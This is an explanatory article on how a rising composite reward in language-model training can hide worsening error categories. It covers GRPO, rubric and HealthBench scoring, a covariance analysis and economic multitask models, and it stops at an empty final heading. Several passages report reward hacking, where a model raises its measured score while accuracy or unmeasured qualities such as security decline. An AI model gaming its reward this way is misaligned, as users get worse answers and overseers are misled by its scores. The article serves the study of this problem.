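# How a rising overall reward score can hide worsening error types

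## Composite rewards and error categories

A composite reward combines several measures of quality into a single number that developers train a language model to increase. The measures might be accuracy, completeness and brevity for a summary, or whether a computer program runs and passes its tests. An error category is a kind of mistake that evaluators count separately, such as an unsupported claim, an omission or a security flaw. A category regression occurs when a change to a model makes errors in one category more frequent or more severe. This can happen during training even while the composite reward rises.

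### Training on a reward

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities. The model produces answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

A common way to do this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on training a model to reason at length, each group has 16 answers, and the push on each answer is

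push = (reward of this answer − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7, so the update makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged. In this standard form, every token of an answer gets the same weight, so the procedure requires exactly one number per answer. Developers who care about more than one quality must first combine their measures into a single number, and any rule for doing this is called a scalarization.

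### Where the single number comes from

The plainest scalarization is a weighted sum. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, train an agent that searches for documents and writes long research reports. Half of its reward depends on the content of the report, a fifth on the format, a fifth on the quality of the citations and a tenth on whether the agent searched enough. The first-stage model in *DeepSeek-R1* had a simpler reward, correctness plus format, with equal weight on each. (Equal weights are still weights. Somebody decided that the two things matter equally, or didn't think about it.)

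Correctness is easy to check in mathematics because the answer is known. It is much harder to check in a medical consultation or an essay, so developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for marking an answer. The marker is usually a judge model, a language model that grades outputs for training or evaluation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) expresses the resulting reward as the sum of each criterion's score multiplied by its weight. Shan and Shao consider it an advantage that people can read the criteria, whereas a bare score comes with no explanation.

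*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a list. For each medical or scientific question, a language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one. In one version of the method, the weights are 1.0 for an "Essential" criterion, 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall". A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Pitfalls are worded positively, for instance that the response avoids misinformation. An answer that contains misinformation therefore loses a weight of 0.9, slightly less than the 1.0 lost by leaving out one essential item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that also allows negative weights and gives credit for each fault the answer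 avoids.

Rubrics have moved from research papers into the training of large models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a reward for reasoning and agent tasks that combines the outcome, a length penalty and language consistency. For general tasks, each prompt has its own rubric. With *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped its older learned scoring models. On tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics.

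Those older scoring models are the remaining source of composite rewards, and the least transparent. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers, record which answer is better, and train a model to predict the preference as a single score. For the helpfulness part of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek collected 66,000 such pairs, used another of its models to compare the answers, and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the data so that the scoring model would not simply learn to favor long ones. Accuracy, tone, completeness and format all affect the score, but nobody has written down how much each counts. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, calls this score a proxy that is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs.

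A rubric doesn't guarantee visible weights either. In another version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues give the judge model the whole rubric and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the judge to weight the explicit criteria.

### Metrics that keep the parts apart

A decomposed metric is an evaluation that reports each quality or error category separately. Summarization, code and medical advice each have their own.

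For summaries, the usual method is to break the text into claims and check them one at a time. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, apply it to notes that a model writes from a conversation between doctor and patient. A judge model extracts the factual claims from both texts. Then:

- Claim precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports. This is faithfulness, and one minus faithfulness is the rate of unsupported claims.
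- Claim recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note includes. This is coverage, which medical papers tend to call completeness, and one minus coverage is the rate of omissions.

Precision and recall make a decomposed metric as long as they stay separate. Jhaveri and colleagues merge them for training into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, and at that point the metric has become a composite reward. (In their experiment both parts improved, so a merged score doesn't always hide a loss.)

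Code can be checked more mechanically. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right one, and *DeepSeek-R1* bases its reward for competition programming on a set of such tests. A static analyzer scans the source code without running it and flags patterns that programmers know to be dangerous, but a flagged pattern may not be a real flaw. An exploit settles whether the flaw is real by attacking the running program. These checks catch different errors, so a program can pass every test and still let an attacker read its database.

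The main benchmark for medical answers is OpenAI's HealthBench. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations with either lay people or professionals, each with its own rubric. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how answers are scored. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. Negative scores are set to 0.

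One example concerns a patient with hemophilia whose joint bleed continues after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning intravenous fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The answer mentions fluids but gives no dose and doesn't tell the user to call for help, so it earns 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25 points, and its score is set to 0. If the answer had also given the dose, it would have scored 5 out of 25, or 0.20, while still not telling the user to call for help.

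HealthBench produces a composite score and a decomposed one from the same marks, because each criterion also belongs to one of five axes:

- accuracy: whether the answer is factually correct and signals uncertainty where the evidence is unclear
- completeness: whether the answer includes everything essential
- context awareness: whether the answer fits the user's role, region and situation, and asks for missing details when it needs them
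- communication quality: whether the answer is clear and pitched at the right level
- instruction following: whether the answer does what the user asked, without compromising safety

The conversations are separately grouped into seven themes: emergency referrals, context-seeking, global health, health data tasks, tailoring language to the user's expertise, responding under uncertainty, and depth of response. An axis is broader than an error category. For example, the accuracy axis covers both wrong facts and correct statements made with too much confidence, so even a score for a single axis combines different types of error.

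### A summarizer that improves and gets worse

Suppose developers score a summarizer from 0 to 1 on coverage, faithfulness and brevity, weighted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Measure | Weight | Before training | After training | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.08 |
| Faithfulness | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.02 |
| Total | | 0.74 | 0.80 | +0.06 |

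The rise in the total from 0.74 to 0.80 hides the fact that the share of claims unsupported by the source has doubled, from 10% to 20%. A summary with twenty claims would now have four unsupported ones instead of two. But the share of important content that the summary omits has fallen from 40% to 20%, which is a real gain. The total is calculated correctly, and replacing the weighted sum with the F1 score wouldn't expose the problem, because F1 also rises, from 0.72 to 0.80.

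The example tracks only how often the error occurs, but its severity can also change. If the two earlier unsupported claims were wrong dates and the four new ones include a wrong drug dose, the regression is worse than a doubling, which a count of claims would not show.

### Accepted trades, unnoticed trades and unmeasured losses

Whether a regression in one error category is a problem depends on how it happened, and people arguing about composite rewards often fail to distinguish three cases.

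In an accepted trade, the designers know about the loss and would choose it again. DeepSeek found that its reasoning model mixed English and Chinese in its working, so it added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this made a smaller test model slightly worse at coding. The company kept the reward because people prefer output they can read.

A trade is unnoticed when the measurements would have revealed the loss but nobody looked. The summarizer is an example if its developers watch only the total while the faithfulness score falls in their logs. A fair test is whether they would have agreed to the change if they had seen the 10% and the 20%. They might have for a news digest that an editor will check anyway, but it's hard to imagine them agreeing for a hospital discharge letter. So the same numbers can be an accepted trade for one product and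 an unnoticed one for another.

A decline is harder to catch when the reward has no term for what got worse. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists the parts of a reward for code: 1.0 for passing all the tests, 1.0 for avoiding trivial solutions, 0.5 for code that parses, and 0.6 for correct layout and a non-empty section of reasoning. None of these parts measures security. A program that passes its tests but inserts a user's input directly into a database command, a classic vulnerability, could receive the full reward.

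Reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward while moving away from the quality the reward stands for, also tends to show up in unmeasured losses. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, used rubrics that left important kinds of failure unspecified, and found that rubric scores rose while factual correctness and conciseness fell.

Developers can sometimes add a penalty for a problem that the reward would otherwise miss. A rubric that only checks whether an answer contains certain things doesn't penalize padding, and *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) notes that such rewards naturally encourage longer answers. Its remedy is a penalty on any solution over 750 words. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a gentler version, in which a response starts to lose reward past 4,096 tokens, up to a maximum of 0.5. Both penalties use length as a proxy for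 padding.

The remedy for a worsening error type depends on whether the composite reward has a term for it. If it does, gains on other terms have hidden the loss, and changing the weights can reverse that trade. Changing the weights won't help if no term measures the error. With a learned preference model, it may be impossible to tell which has happened, because nobody can list what the model measures.

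Researchers and developers have proposed four main responses. The first is to keep the single score but choose better weights, so that a loss of faithfulness lowers the score as much as it should. The second is to split the reward into its parts and rebalance them during training so that none dominates. The third, which is stricter, is to set limits that gains elsewhere cannot offset. This can be done with a gate, which withholds some or all of the reward unless an answer meets a stated condition, or with a constraint, which requires training to keep one measure within a limit while improving another. The fourth is to report every error category next to the total, so that whoever decides to release or use the model can see whether any errors got worse as the score rose.

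## Why the total can rise while one part falls

Training on a composite reward makes high-scoring answers more common. If a model's high-scoring answers tend to be less accurate than its low-scoring ones, training makes the model less accurate, even though accuracy counts toward the score.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, turn this into a formula. It uses five symbols:

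- x is a prompt and y is an answer to it
- p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x
- s(x,y) is the total score of that answer
- r(x,y) is its score on one component, such as accuracy
- η (the Greek letter eta) is the step size, which controls how far one training step can move the model

They start from an idealized training step. The step picks new probabilities that raise the expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from the old probabilities. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, divided by η. This problem has an exact solution:

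p_new(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(η · s(x,y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When η is small, exp(η · s) is close to 1 + η · s, and Z(x) is close to 1 + η · s̄(x), where s̄(x) is the average score for the prompt. The solution then simplifies to

p_new(y|x) ≈ p(y|x) · [1 + η · (s(x,y) − s̄(x))]

An answer gains probability if it beats the average and loses probability if it doesn't, much as in GRPO. To get the new average of the component, multiply both sides by r(x,y) and add up over all answers. Subtracting the old average leaves

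change in average r ≈ η · (average over prompts of Cov(r, s))

Cov(r, s), the covariance of the component with the total, is the mean of r × s minus the product of the means of r and s, all taken over the model's own answers to one prompt. It is positive if answers with a high total also tend to do well on the component, and negative if they tend to do badly. The approximation error shrinks with η², so for a small enough step, the sign of the average covariance determines whether the component rises or falls, provided that average isn't zero.

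Replacing r with the total gives Cov(s, s), the variance of the total, which can't be negative. To a first approximation, then, a small step of this kind never lowers the average total. It can still lower the average of one part if that part's covariance with the total is negative.

For a weighted sum with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the covariance of component m splits into

Cov(r_m, s) = w_m · Var(r_m) + Σ w_j · Cov(r_m, r_j), summing over the other components j

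The first term is the effect of rewarding the component itself. It is never negative, and it grows with the component's weight and with how much the model's answers differ on that component. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally accurate, the first term for accuracy is close to zero, however large its weight. The second term is the effect of rewarding everything else in the score.

### Two types of answer

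Suppose a model gives two types of answers to medical questions, each half the time. Type A answers are thorough but contain some mistakes, while type B answers are brief and careful. The score weights completeness and accuracy equally, and the step size is 10.

| | Completeness | Accuracy | Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 50% | 73% |
| Type B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 50% | 27% |
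| Average before | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | | |
| Average after | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 | | |

With two types of answer, the covariance is the product of the two shares, the gap in accuracy and the gap in score:

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.9) × (0.8 − 0.7) = −0.005

The covariance law therefore gives a change in accuracy of about 10 × −0.005 = −0.05. The exact calculation is close to that. The step multiplies the odds of type A by exp(10 × 0.1), or 2.72, which raises its share to 73% and lowers accuracy by 0.046. (A step size of 10 sounds large, but what matters is its product with the score gap, which is only 0.1.)

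Accuracy contributes 0.5 × 0.01 = +0.005 to the covariance, and completeness contributes 0.5 × −0.02 = −0.010, so accuracy falls. Completeness has the larger effect because it differs by 0.4 between the two types, while accuracy differs by only 0.2, so equal weights don't give the two qualities equal influence. With only these two answers available, training can raise one quality only by lowering the other. Accuracy would need more than two-thirds of the weight to rise.

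The outcome changes if the model sometimes does well on both qualities. Suppose one answer in ten scores 0.9 on both, and types A and B share the rest equally. Accuracy starts at 0.81, and the first step still lowers it to 0.80 because type A becomes so much more common relative to type B. By the second step, type B is already rare and the answers that score well on both are becoming more common, so accuracy rises to 0.83. The covariance has changed sign, although the reward and the prompt are the same. It can also change in the other direction, so a component can improve for a while and then decline.

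### How often accuracy fell in practice

Lu and Jiang looked for this effect on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their reward had three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

- accuracy: the final answer matches the reference
- clarity: the response marks its final answer and shows some step-by-step structure, such as bullet points or words like "first" and "then"
- conciseness: the response is shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the target shrinks as the model's responses do

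The researchers counted a component as suffering interference if it fell from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range while another component improved. Their 30 runs covered three small models and ten ways of combining the rewards, nine from earlier work and one of their own. Interference appeared in 19 runs, and accuracy was the component that fell in all of them. Eighteen of the 19 were on two versions of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Repeating the experiment with GRPO produced interference in 21 of 30 runs, again with all but one on Qwen2.5.

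The definition measures the fall from the peak, so a model can meet it and still finish training better than it started. Under equal weights, the base version of Qwen2.5 started at an accuracy of 0.02, peaked at about 0.50 and finished at 0.36. The version that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions started at 0.48 and finished lower, between 0.38 and 0.46, under nine of the ten methods.

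Reinforcement learning is often unstable, so accuracy might have fallen anyway. To check, Lu and Jiang trained the base version on each part of the reward alone.

| Reward | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

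Early in training, the accuracy-only runs and the combined runs were close, at 0.51 and 0.47. The accuracy-only runs later lost 0.06 from their peak, and the combined runs lost 0.14. Instability may therefore account for some of the fall, but more than half appears only when the model trains on all three parts together. Response length may explain this, because a model that works out problems in writing probably needs more than 113 tokens for the harder ones. The conciseness-only runs ended with two-token responses, none of them correct.

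Accuracy on similar problems also fell in two larger models, from 0.67 to 0.51 in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and from 0.74 to 0.51 in Ministral-8B, made by the French company Mistral. But in Qwen3-8B, a newer Alibaba model, accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 while responses shrank from about 1,900 tokens to about 650. Each result comes from a single run, and these models are far smaller than the ones most people use.

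### What the law misses

The covariance law only partly explains why one part can fall while the total rises. On MATH-500, the covariance of accuracy with the total was negative for fewer than 1% of training prompts, yet accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Coverage in the summarization runs and the pass rate in the coding runs also fell with almost no negative covariance.

The law fit the results better on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where Lu and Jiang used word count (up to 150 words) as a stand-in for helpfulness. The covariance of helpfulness with the total was negative on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness fell by 0.04 while compliance with the instructions rose by 0.19. But the average covariance was slightly above zero, and the drop in helpfulness was barely larger than the spread between repeated runs.

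Lu and Jiang's explanation is that the law is local, meaning it describes only a single small step. That explanation is incomplete, because if every step raised accuracy, accuracy shouldn't fall over hundreds of steps. Something the formula leaves out must account for the fall. One possibility is that the idealized step adjusts each answer's probability separately, while real training adjusts parameters that all the answers share. Another is that Lu and Jiang measured covariance on the training prompts and accuracy on different problems.

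They also needed to explain why Qwen2.5 suffered so much more than Qwen3. The obvious explanation, that the three parts of the reward push the model's parameters in opposite directions, didn't fit. When they compared the gradients (the directions in which each part would move the parameters), they seldom found them opposed, on any of the three models. Their own explanation uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition from optimization theory:

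½ · ‖gradient of V‖² ≥ μ · (V_best − V)

V is the model's expected total score on a prompt, and V_best is the highest it could reach. If μ is well above zero, the gradient can't vanish while V is below V_best, so training doesn't get stuck. In this analysis, μ is large when the model already gives the best answer a fair amount of probability, when that answer scores well, and when the updates from different tokens reinforce one another. If μ is small, training can stall on answers that satisfy only the easy parts of the reward, such as short ones with tidy formatting.

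This is plausible but untested, since Lu and Jiang consider some of the quantities too computationally demanding to calculate for modern language models. A large μ also protects only the total, so a model can converge smoothly on a high score while one component gets worse.

### Qualities the reward leaves out

Nothing in the derivation of the covariance law requires r to be part of the score. The law applies equally to a quality q that the reward doesn't measure. Its weight is zero, so its pull on itself disappears, leaving

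Cov(q, s) = Σ w_j · Cov(q, r_j)

How training affects an unmeasured quality depends entirely on how that quality varies with the measured ones. For example, if the reward measures only correctness, training still improves security when a model's correct programs also tend to be its secure ones. But if the programs that pass the tests tend to be the insecure ones, security declines and no term in the reward penalizes the decline.

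Economists have a reason to expect the bad case: qualities often compete for the same effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents of the idea feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the tests. In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. When the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is a positive factor times

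B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured task and on the unmeasured one. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the worker's personal cost of effort, is the amount of effort that leaves the unmeasured task for each extra unit put into the measured one. The bonus should therefore reflect the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces, so the best bonus can be zero or negative. But if doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus. In training, the covariance between a measured quality and an unmeasured one has a similar role.

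In their starkest result, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worthless if the contractor puts no effort into those. Among contracts that add a proportional bonus to a fixed wage, the best one then has no bonus for timeliness, because any bonus would draw all of the contractor's effort to the schedule. On a flat wage, the contractor is willing to work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for timeliness as well as courtesy and attention to detail.

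The contractor result applies only partly to language models, because it depends on people being willing to do some work without a bonus. The nearest equivalent for a model is to skip training on the measured quality and keep its existing ability, which developers seldom want. "Effort" is also a metaphor for most of what a model does. But response length is a real budget, and in the MATH-500 runs the reward for brevity used it up.

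Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' model directly to AI. In their version, developers care about more qualities than their evaluation covers, and the AI system splits a limited budget of effort according to a mix of what the evaluation rewards and what the developers value. Wang and Huang prove that every quality outside the evaluation gets less effort than it would under the ideal split, as long as every quality gets some effort. The result doesn't depend on the training method.

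A small example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Take two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and an evaluation that covers only the first. If the mix is half and half, the system acts as though the second quality were worth half as much as the first. It spends 80% of its effort on the first quality and 20% on the second, where the ideal is an even split. The total value is only 5% below the ideal, but the second quality is 37% below it. (The theorem compares the system with an ideal one, not with its earlier self, so it doesn't prove that a neglected quality will decline during training.)

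Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a much harsher conclusion by letting the optimization run on indefinitely. They make four main assumptions:

- people care about several qualities, and more of each is always better
- the AI system's objective includes only some of them, and it increases with each one it includes
- resources are limited, so raising one quality eventually means lowering another
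- the system keeps going until its objective gets as high as possible

One theorem is that if the system settles down, every quality missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If a missing quality were above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

The second theorem gives conditions under which overall value falls below any given level. The missing qualities must be able to fall far enough, and it is sufficient, with some technical conditions, that each further gain in a quality is worth less relative to the resources it uses.

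Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the system's total value is the sum of the four. None can go below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total value of 16, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement. As the system moves resources toward those two, the objective keeps rising. The total value rises to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero.

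Language models don't train forever and a faithfulness score can't go below zero, so the conclusion about unlimited harm doesn't apply to them. Scarce resources also matter only once the easy improvements have run out. Qwen3-8B became more accurate and more concise at the same time, so it evidently had room to improve on both. But the rise and fall in the example could still happen in training. Finding no harm at an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about a later one, even if the reward stays the same.

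Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to have the system hold constant every quality missing from the objective. Gains in a suitably chosen objective are then real gains, but the system must protect qualities that perhaps nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. In their model, this works as long as the system wastes no resources and changes things slowly compared with the pace of revision.

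### When reward errors are harmless or helpful

Not every gap or mistake in a reward does damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study cases in which an answer's reward differs from its true worth, and they sort these errors by their effect on training. Their analysis covers policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In the simplest version, the push on each answer is

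push = (probability of the answer) × (its reward − average reward)

A common answer therefore gets a bigger push than a rare one with the same reward. The idealized step behind the covariance law lacks this bias, which may be another reason the law missed some declines.

Shang and colleagues find two kinds of harmless error. One is a wrong reward that is below the average. An answer with such a reward generally loses probability, so it hardly matters how far below average the reward is, unless the answer is actually the best one. The other is a wrong reward for an answer that the model almost never gives. For instance, a reward that doesn't penalize a certain security flaw in code does little harm if the model almost never writes code with that flaw. But this second kind of error is only guaranteed to be harmless if the answer's starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially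 with the length of training.

In one familiar kind of harmful error, a bad answer gets a higher reward than the best one, and training leads to reward hacking. In a subtler kind, a bad answer that the model often produces gets a middling reward. Even if the best answer has a higher reward, training can first shift most of the probability to the common one, which stalls progress for a long time.

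The same mechanism makes some reward errors helpful. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the model gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average reward is −0.62. If the rewards are all correct, the push is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 toward the best answer and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 toward the mediocre one, more than 17 times as strong. Once the mediocre answer dominates, the average is near 0.8, and the push toward the best answer is weak because that answer is very rare and only 0.2 above the average. If the mediocre answer's reward is wrongly set at −1, training moves toward the best answer from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

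One experiment compared two rewards for training a small Qwen3 model with GRPO on prompts that each contained two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the half points sometimes taught it only that constraint, whereas the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where the half points taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the model learns only the easy constraint, the half-point total still rises, so it can be misleading even if the model gets no worse at the hard one.

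The proofs cover a single prompt, a simplified model and exact gradients. Errors are also hard to classify without knowing the true value of the answers, which developers usually don't know. Shang and colleagues used the classification to try to predict which of 13 reward models would improve a language model most. Their adjusted measure of accuracy usually predicted this better than the standard one, but its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

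## The case for a single score with better weights

The simplest response to a hidden regression is to keep one score and correct its weights. Defenders of this approach point out that a developer with two versions of a model must release one, and that a training method such as GRPO must rank the answers in a group. If one option has fewer omissions and the other has fewer unsupported claims, any ranking implies how many omissions are as bad as one unsupported claim. A weighted score states that number explicitly, so colleagues can dispute it.

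### One criterion for each decision

Companies that run websites reached a similar position through A/B tests, which show two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) observe in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* that a change very often improves one important metric and hurts another. They consider it essential to have an overall evaluation criterion, a single metric that builds in the trade-offs. They also recommend computing hundreds of other metrics to reveal surprises, but would still base the decision on the one criterion.

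Their opening example comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A team tested ads with extra links to pages on the advertiser's site. Revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and users engaged less, probably because the ads took up more space. When the team offset the extra space by showing fewer ads, the effect on users was neutral and the links still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year. The criterion was to raise revenue per user without degrading engagement. It ruled out a loss of engagement instead of weighing that loss against revenue, so a single criterion in practice isn't always a weighted sum.

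### Reading the exchange rate

In a weighted sum, one point of quality A counts as much as (weight of A / weight of B) points of quality B. The summarizer described earlier had weights of 0.4 for coverage, 0.4 for faithfulness and 0.2 for brevity, so one point of faithfulness counted as much as one point of coverage or two points of brevity.

Suppose a summary makes twenty claims and its source contains twenty important facts, so that each claim or fact is worth 5 percentage points. Under these weights, including one more important fact makes up for one more unsupported claim. Many people who would accept weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would object to that trade.

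The same arithmetic shows how far the weights would have to move. Training raised coverage by 0.20 and brevity by 0.10 and lowered faithfulness by 0.10. With w as the faithfulness weight and the others unchanged, the total changes by

0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 − w × 0.10 = 0.10 − 0.10w

This is zero when w = 1.0, so the faithfulness weight would have to rise from 0.4 to 1.0 before the change stopped raising the score. One unsupported claim would then cancel two and a half extra facts. The new weights still wouldn't rule out a regression, because a 30-point gain in coverage would outweigh the same loss of faithfulness.

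Teams that refuse to set weights still trade the scores off against each other when they decide what to release. A team that looks at the three separate scores and releases the new summarizer has implicitly accepted that gaining 20 points of coverage and 10 of brevity is worth at least as much as the 10 points of faithfulness it loses.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives an example of choosing a weight deliberately. It trains search agents on the score of their final answer plus 0.25 times a measure of how much relevant material they retrieved. Both run from 0 to 1, so the retrieval bonus can never lift a fully wrong answer above a fully correct one. It can still reverse the order of partly correct answers. For example, an answer scoring 0.6 after a perfect search totals 0.85, while one scoring 0.8 after a useless search totals 0.80. Before training on the combined score, the researchers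 tried several weights on 3,840 saved search attempts and counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two answers. Any developer who has saved outputs can run this check with little extra work.

### When preferences reduce to one number

The practical argument rests on a theoretical one about whether a single number can express everything a developer wants. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that maximizing one reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. They point out that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. But they think intelligence would emerge under almost any reward, even one for collecting round pebbles. Their hypothesis is therefore little help in choosing weights, since two rewards could produce equally capable systems that make very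 different mistakes.

An older claim is more relevant here. Sutton, one of the paper's authors, had proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when this is true. They start with four standard conditions from decision theory, which apply to outcomes and to gambles between outcomes:

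- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage.
- Continuity: if A is the best option, B the middle one and C the worst, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

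A person's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a numerical utility whose average over each gamble's possible outcomes ranks all gambles in the person's order of preference. Releasing a model is a gamble in this sense because nobody knows which outputs users will get.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, about time. Putting the same event before two possible futures must either leave the strength of the preference between them unchanged or shrink it by a fixed factor. The reward can then be calculated from the latest step alone. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had shown that no such step-by-step reward can express certain tasks, and Bowling and colleagues trace one type of counterexample to a violation of the fifth condition. The condition matters less for language models, because the reward is usually given for a finished answer and can depend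 on all of it.

Continuity is the condition that people concerned about severe errors are most likely to reject. Let A be a perfect summary, B a summary with one minor omission and C a summary with a fatal drug dose. Continuity requires a person to accept some sufficiently small chance of C to get A instead of B. Someone who would accept no chance of C has preferences that no single number can represent. The usual reply is that anyone who releases a summarizer for medical notes has already accepted some chance of C. I find this convincing about release decisions, though a hospital can still decide not to use a summarizer.

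The theorem also leaves open what the single number looks like. It guarantees a utility for whole outcomes, and that utility needn't be a weighted sum of coverage, faithfulness and brevity. One wrong dose could cancel everything else in the summary. The case for a single number is therefore stronger than the case for any particular set of weights. (A fixed limit on an average error rate breaks both independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues show, so defenders of such limits have to give up both conditions.)

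Some goals depend on how often a system does each thing, and *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue, Singh and colleagues, 2021) shows that a fixed reward can't express certain goals of this kind. Wanting a model's answers to vary from user to user is probably one of them, since variety can only be judged across several answers.

### Plain sums in training

A good score is of little use if models can't learn from it. Researchers have proposed many specialized methods for training on several tasks at once, often because they suspected the tasks interfere with one another. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these methods with simply adding up the errors on all the tasks. It used three image benchmarks, one with 40 tasks, and a set of simulated robot tasks.

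None of the specialized methods consistently beat the plain sum when it was combined with standard techniques for stabilizing training and preventing overfitting. The plain sum was also much faster. A run on 50 robot tasks took about 15 hours, while three of the specialized methods took more than a week. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialized methods had looked better partly because they happen to reduce overfitting.

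This is good evidence that a complicated method isn't necessarily better, but weaker evidence about error categories. On two of the image benchmarks, the main result was accuracy averaged over all the tasks, not accuracy on each one. The experiments also didn't include language models. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), a more recent paper on language models, reports better results from adjusting the weights automatically during training.

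### Losing sight of the parts

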